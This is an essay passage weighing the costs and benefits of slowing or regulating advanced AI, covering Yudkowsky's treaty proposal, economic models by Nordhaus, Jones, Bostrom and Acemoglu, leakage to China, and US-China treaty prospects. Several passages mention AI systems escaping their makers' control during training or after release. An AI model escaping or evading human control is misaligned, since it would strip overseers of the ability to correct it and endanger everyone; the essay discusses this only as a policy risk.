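In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a much stronger law and acknowledges that law is force. He argues that lawful force is different because people can predict and avoid it. A taxpayer who pays on time knows that nobody will come with a gun, whereas someone threatened by bandits can't know what will keep the bandits away. For AI, he wants a clear limit set well short of superintelligence, with the specialised chips gathered in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Under his proposal, a company could avoid the use of force against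 it by staying within the limit.

If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, Yudkowsky would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he would let cities and countries try different laws and let people choose where to live. He thinks a treaty is required only for a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet. A libertarian could accept most of this reasoning and disagree only about whether AI is such a product.

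Predictable rules answer the fear that officials will use vague powers against their enemies. But Yudkowsky admits that a predictable law can still be bad, since a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest can predict that too. Predictability also doesn't prevent the concentration of power. The supervisors of those data centres would control the world's most powerful computers, and a precise rule for companies wouldn't limit what the supervisors do with them. The treaty would need equally precise rules for its own inspectors, such as a ban on training larger models themselves and a right for every member country to inspect the sites.

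Enforcement between countries is the hardest part to keep predictable. If diplomacy failed, Yudkowsky would have the great powers launch conventional airstrikes on a secret data centre even in North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate, and stresses that the warning must be clear in advance, because wars have begun when one government misread another's threats. But a government can understand a threat and still think it is a bluff, so anyone who supports a treaty enforced this way has to count the added chance of nuclear war against it.

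## Does slowing AI cost more than it saves?

A law can do harm by delaying something useful, even if it creates no new danger. If AI helped find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients and their families would gain far more than the company that built the model. Economists who count AI's harm to outsiders have to count these benefits too.

### Should governments subsidise AI instead?

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared how much new technology cut production costs with how much companies earned above a normal return on capital. By his estimate, an innovator keeps about 7% of the savings at first, and that share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals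 catch up, falling below 1% after ten years. Customers get nearly all the rest through lower prices.

If the same were true of an AI project that earned its owner $10 billion, the project would be worth about $455 billion to society. It would be worth building even with a 2 in 5 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Most of the $455 billion would go to customers. They aren't outsiders in the strict sense, but the owner ignores their gain when deciding what to build, and they would lose that gain if a law stopped the project. On these numbers, a government should subsidise the project instead of taxing it.

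This is a strong objection to strict rules against moderate harms, but a much weaker objection to rules meant to prevent extinction. Everyone's lives are together valued at $80,000 trillion, so a benefit of $455 billion justifies an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 176,000.

Nordhaus's figure is also an average for a whole economy over half a century, and it may not fit companies racing to build nearly the same product. If a rival would have released an equally good model three months later, the first company gives the world only three months of extra benefit, yet it may win most of the market. The reward for being first can therefore make companies go faster than the benefits justify, even if the product is perfectly safe.

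A government can also fund research on AI that designs medicines while requiring tests of any model that can attack a hospital's computers, just as it funds vaccine research and controls who may keep smallpox. This doesn't entirely remove the conflict between limiting AI's risks and gaining its benefits, because the most capable general models may be both the most dangerous and the most useful to scientists.

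### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed economic growth against the risk of human extinction. In his model, advanced AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings some chance that it kills everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% that AI adds. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so society should stop at once. At today's American incomes, the loss equals the gain when the risk is about 1.7% a year.

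As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra money, so at some point even a 1% risk is no longer worth taking. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value.

| Value of extra income | Years of AI use at 1% risk a year | Growth in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
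| Falls fast (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Falls faster (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, so people keep accepting the risk of extinction for 40 years. By comparison, American income per head only doubled in the past 40 years, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of the paper from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. When γ is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before. With Jones's numbers, even infinite wealth would then make life only one sixth better than the average American's life today, so nobody should accept more than about a 14% chance of extinction to get it.

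Jones says he made up the risks of 1% and 2%, and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. If AI added only 1% a year, the limit would fall from 1.7% to about 0.17%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% by 2100 is about 0.005% a year, which is below either limit. An estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, which is acceptable if AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast but not if its effect is more ordinary.

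Jones also points out that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them. A limit on AI that suits an average American could therefore be too strict for a farmer in Malawi. The farmer can't vote in American elections, and so has no vote on either the limit or whether to take the risk.

The conclusion changes if AI also helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra money does, and they can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. If AI doubled people's remaining lives from 40 years to 80, it would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 50%. Jones finds that falling death rates can justify large risks even for people who care little about extra money.

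### Bostrom's argument from ordinary death

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, has since argued against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because he sees humanity as like a patient with severe heart disease who may die in the operation but will certainly die without it.

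His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is so low that people would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

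(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The model also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom accepts that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and he allows for this in later versions of the model.

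Bostrom also models the more realistic question of how long to wait before launching. In these models, safety research gradually lowers the risk of a launch while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If the initial risk is low, launching immediately is usually best. If it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and never launching is justified only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls. Waiting gains almost nothing if research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast.

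Bostrom thinks researchers would learn fastest once they had a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for some months, or perhaps a few years, before its full release. Someone who fears that a system could escape during training or testing would want to pause earlier, before the system exists.

These models probably overstate how many people would die during a short delay. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he mentions come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, because so many people are young. The best delays are therefore probably longer than his calculations suggest.

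Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, whereas a delay of a few years would hardly affect them. Anyone who gives future lives much weight will want to wait longer. Bostrom left them out deliberately, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

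A libertarian could also resist the comparison with surgery because a patient chooses an operation for himself, while an AI developer would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have not agreed to it. Even if the gamble raised average life expectancy, that would not give a company the right to impose it on those who object. But people who are dying could also object to a law that kept a cure from them, so consent doesn't clearly favour either side.

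### When does a year's delay save lives?

A simpler calculation avoids most of Bostrom's assumptions. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Let *f* be the share of those deaths that AI-driven medicine would eventually prevent. If a law delays that medicine by a year, it costs *f* × 60 million lives. If it also cuts the chance of extinction by *c*, it saves *c* × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

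*c* = *f* × 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion = *f* × 0.73%

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.073 |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0073 |

If slowing AI delays a cure from 2040 to 2041, people will die who could have been saved, even though the cure would have spent years in clinical trials anyway. However, a law that slows only the largest general models would still let scientists use existing models and specialised ones, so it would delay many cures by much less than a year.

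The calculation treats every death as equally bad. Most people who die in a given year are old, and an ordinary cure might give them ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from an average person. If years of life matter more than the number of deaths, the cut in extinction risk needed to break even is only a quarter as large. This adjustment disappears if AI can make old people young again, because they would then lose as much by dying as anyone else.

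Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger a year of safety research would remove. In the baseline version of Gan's racing model, it removes nearly two thirds. If the risk of extinction were 10%, this would lower it by almost 7 percentage points, about nine times the reduction needed for the delay to save lives on balance, even if AI would abolish death. If the risk were 0.4%, the reduction would be only about 0.27 points, so the delay would save lives on balance only if AI medicine would prevent fewer than about 36% of deaths.

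If a year of research removed only a tenth of the danger, the delay would still be worthwhile at a 10% risk of disaster. At a 0.4% risk, it would save lives only if AI would prevent fewer than about 5% of deaths. If nobody learned anything during the delay, it would lead to more deaths at any level of risk. Humanitarian concern can therefore lead someone to oppose a delay if they think AI is fairly safe and are optimistic about what it will do for medicine, or to support one if they expect a serious risk of disaster.

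### Going slowly in order to learn

The usual argument for a delay is that people learn during it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may be harmful. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and costs one to five times as much as the affected industries produce with the technology. Half of the industries that have adopted it by then can't return to their old technology.

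Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 such years, the chance that it is harmful falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is to let a few industries adopt the technology first and the others follow at an increasing rate as people become more confident that it is safe. If the technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

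If growth rises to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that a technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster, because its harmful uses improve along with its good ones. Another is that waiting sacrifices a smaller share of the benefits, since most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. Private companies would adopt it too early because they would bear only part of the damage.

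Acemoglu and Lensman prefer a separate tax for each industry, but they admit that a government would need very detailed information to set these taxes. As a simpler alternative, they suggest letting industries where the damage would be small adopt the technology freely, while making the most dangerous ones wait until a fixed date. This resembles a law that leaves office software unregulated but delays the use of AI to run power stations.

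In the model, people learn about AI's dangers at the same speed however few industries use it. That is a reasonable assumption for dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory, but less so for dangers that appear only in daily use, because keeping AI out of most industries would then slow the learning. The model deals with the use of AI rather than the training of more capable systems, so it is little help in deciding how fast frontier developers should go. It also covers only disasters that the economy survives. If the first clear sign of danger were extinction, nobody could learn from it, and years without an accident would be reassuring only if smaller accidents usually came first.

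### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Governments could also spend heavily on making AI safer without slowing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American regulators put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

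Spending this much makes sense only if it removes the danger. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people alive today. If future people together count for as much as the present population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

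Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, such as risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. In the main example, it would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

How well the spending works, which nobody has measured, therefore matters as much as the size of the risk. In the United States, 8.1% of GDP is roughly $2.5 trillion a year, far more than the few people who know how to do AI safety research could use well. Jones's result is better evidence for a large increase in funding than for any exact figure.

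The same valuation applies to a delay, because income that people give up for safety is a kind of spending. Jones mentions that Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, largely because they limited their own activities to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If slowing AI cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction would be worth $10,000 to an average American, or about 12% of one year's GDP per person. A delay that cost 2% of GDP once would therefore be worth it, but one that left incomes 2% lower for decades would not.

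### Would the work move to China?

A delay saves lives only if it slows AI everywhere. If American rules push dangerous research abroad, Americans lose the benefits of that research but still face much of the risk. Climate economists call a similar effect leakage, when a carbon tax in one country moves factories to another.

Leakage, the movement of AI development abroad, usually weakens a law rather than making it harmful. Suppose a law stops 30 dangerous training projects in the United States but leads foreign developers to start 10 similar ones. If the foreign projects are as dangerous as the American ones, the law still removes two thirds of the danger. If each is three times as dangerous, the total danger stays the same, and if each is four times as dangerous, it increases. Bostrom lists a shift to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states among the ways a pause could backfire.

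Opponents of a slowdown often argue that whichever country builds superintelligence first would gain an advantage that its rivals could never match. China matters most to this argument. In late 2026 the strongest models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes the two countries as competing for technological supremacy, and others, such as Britain, as putting innovation before regulation. China's investment in AI was set to reach $98 billion in 2025, compared with $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States, according to Chatham House.

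American companies lead China by only a few months, so they could not stop alone for long without falling behind. But the short lead also weakens the case for racing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a global treaty, points out that racing ahead of China gives researchers only a couple of months to learn how to make the most dangerous systems safe. If that isn't enough time, the country that wins the race may be the first to lose control of its AI.

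Frontier AI developers would also find it harder than cement makers to move abroad to escape regulation. The largest data centres take years to build, engineers with families may not want to relocate, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and published research, so slowing frontier development in the United States would slow them somewhat too. A country can also apply its rules to every company that sells there, wherever the company trains its models.

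How much AI development a law drives elsewhere depends on how strict the law is. No company will leave California to avoid publishing a safety plan, because publishing one costs so little. A permanent ban on training larger models would give companies and investors a strong reason to move. The objection that regulation would let China pull ahead is therefore strong against a strict limit in only one country, but weak against incident reports, audits or better protection against theft. Protection against theft helps a country keep its lead.

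### What the Kyoto treaty suggests

James Broughel, an economist who is sceptical of AI regulation, compares the AI debate to the 1990s debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. In *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he recommends asking whether human-level AI is possible, how much harm it would do, and whether any policy could prevent that harm at a reasonable cost. He argues that even people who agree that a danger is real should reject a treaty that costs too much or can't work.

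Broughel then sorts the possible answers into eight cases. He prefers resilience, meaning that society gets richer and deals with problems as they come, in four of them, and he doesn't clearly prefer prevention in any. He concludes that resilience should be the default. But this count isn't evidence about AI. People disagree about the other four cases, where AI is dangerous and a policy could work, and Broughel says that either approach might be better in those.

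He also observes that the United States never joined Kyoto but roughly met the target it would have had, which shows that a country can sometimes get the result of a treaty without being bound by it. But much of the fall in American emissions came from cheap natural gas replacing coal, and frontier AI has no substitute that is both safer and as cheap. Global emissions kept rising, partly because Kyoto set no binding limit for China. Kyoto's history is therefore a better argument for including China in an AI agreement than for doing without one.

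The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. It has more than 190 members, and many scholars prefer it to Kyoto, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. Voluntary targets make some sense for the climate, because every ton a country cuts helps a little. They would do less to prevent loss of control of AI, because one reckless developer is enough to cause it.

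Broughel's warning that caution can do harm is more persuasive. His example is golden rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A, a nutrient that children in poor countries often lack. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. Still, he accepts strict rules where a danger is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and mentions software that would make it easy to produce dangerous germs.

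### Could the United States and China make a deal?

The historian Niall Ferguson sees two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. He thinks that Washington leaves its companies alone largely because of China, and that the two governments must therefore reach an agreement before there can be any real control of the companies. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a Financial Times column republished in the Irish Times, reports his argument and calls for a disarmament treaty between the two countries, but predicts that attempts at regulation will fail.

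*International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* proposes a treaty that would apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Auditors would examine a developer's models, its protection against theft and its management. An international network of government safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined, as its supporters acknowledge in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Ideally, it would also cover military systems.

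Whether the two governments would sign depends on what they think the winner of the race would get. If each believes it could control a superintelligence, it expects winning to bring enormous power over the other, so both have a strong motive to cheat. If both believe the system would probably escape its makers' control, neither sees any value in winning, and each would gladly stop if the other did. A shared belief in this danger can therefore make agreement easier, but only if the governments can check on each other.

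In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says an agreement not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume. He thinks evidence will bring both countries closer to one, because if AI improves gradually, officials will be able to see what existing systems can do. Sceptics, in his view, imagine that the danger will always look as abstract as it does now. He is less hopeful about an immediate deal on AI that builds better AI. If progress suddenly accelerated, a small lead could become a huge one, which would make both countries more eager to race just when they most needed to stop.

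Some observers doubt that governments can still cooperate at all. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, takes the fear of AI seriously but says the assumption that the world has the political capacity to stop developing it is fragile. The United States and China have managed one very narrow agreement on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to accept because neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no inspections.

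China regulates AI too. Since 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots to the public, though much of the assessment concerns political content. Chinese researchers also help study the larger dangers. For example, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), a group of Chinese and Western specialists, examined whether countries could treat AI safety as a public good, drawing on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

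The United States and China could begin by sharing methods for testing models and reporting accidents, which helps both without giving either a military advantage. Congress could also pass a strict limit on training that takes effect only once China has adopted an equivalent limit and inspectors can verify it. American companies would not have to stop alone, and by agreeing, China would gain a limit on its American competitors. The race would continue until the law took effect, however, so the law would not help if the danger arrived sooner.
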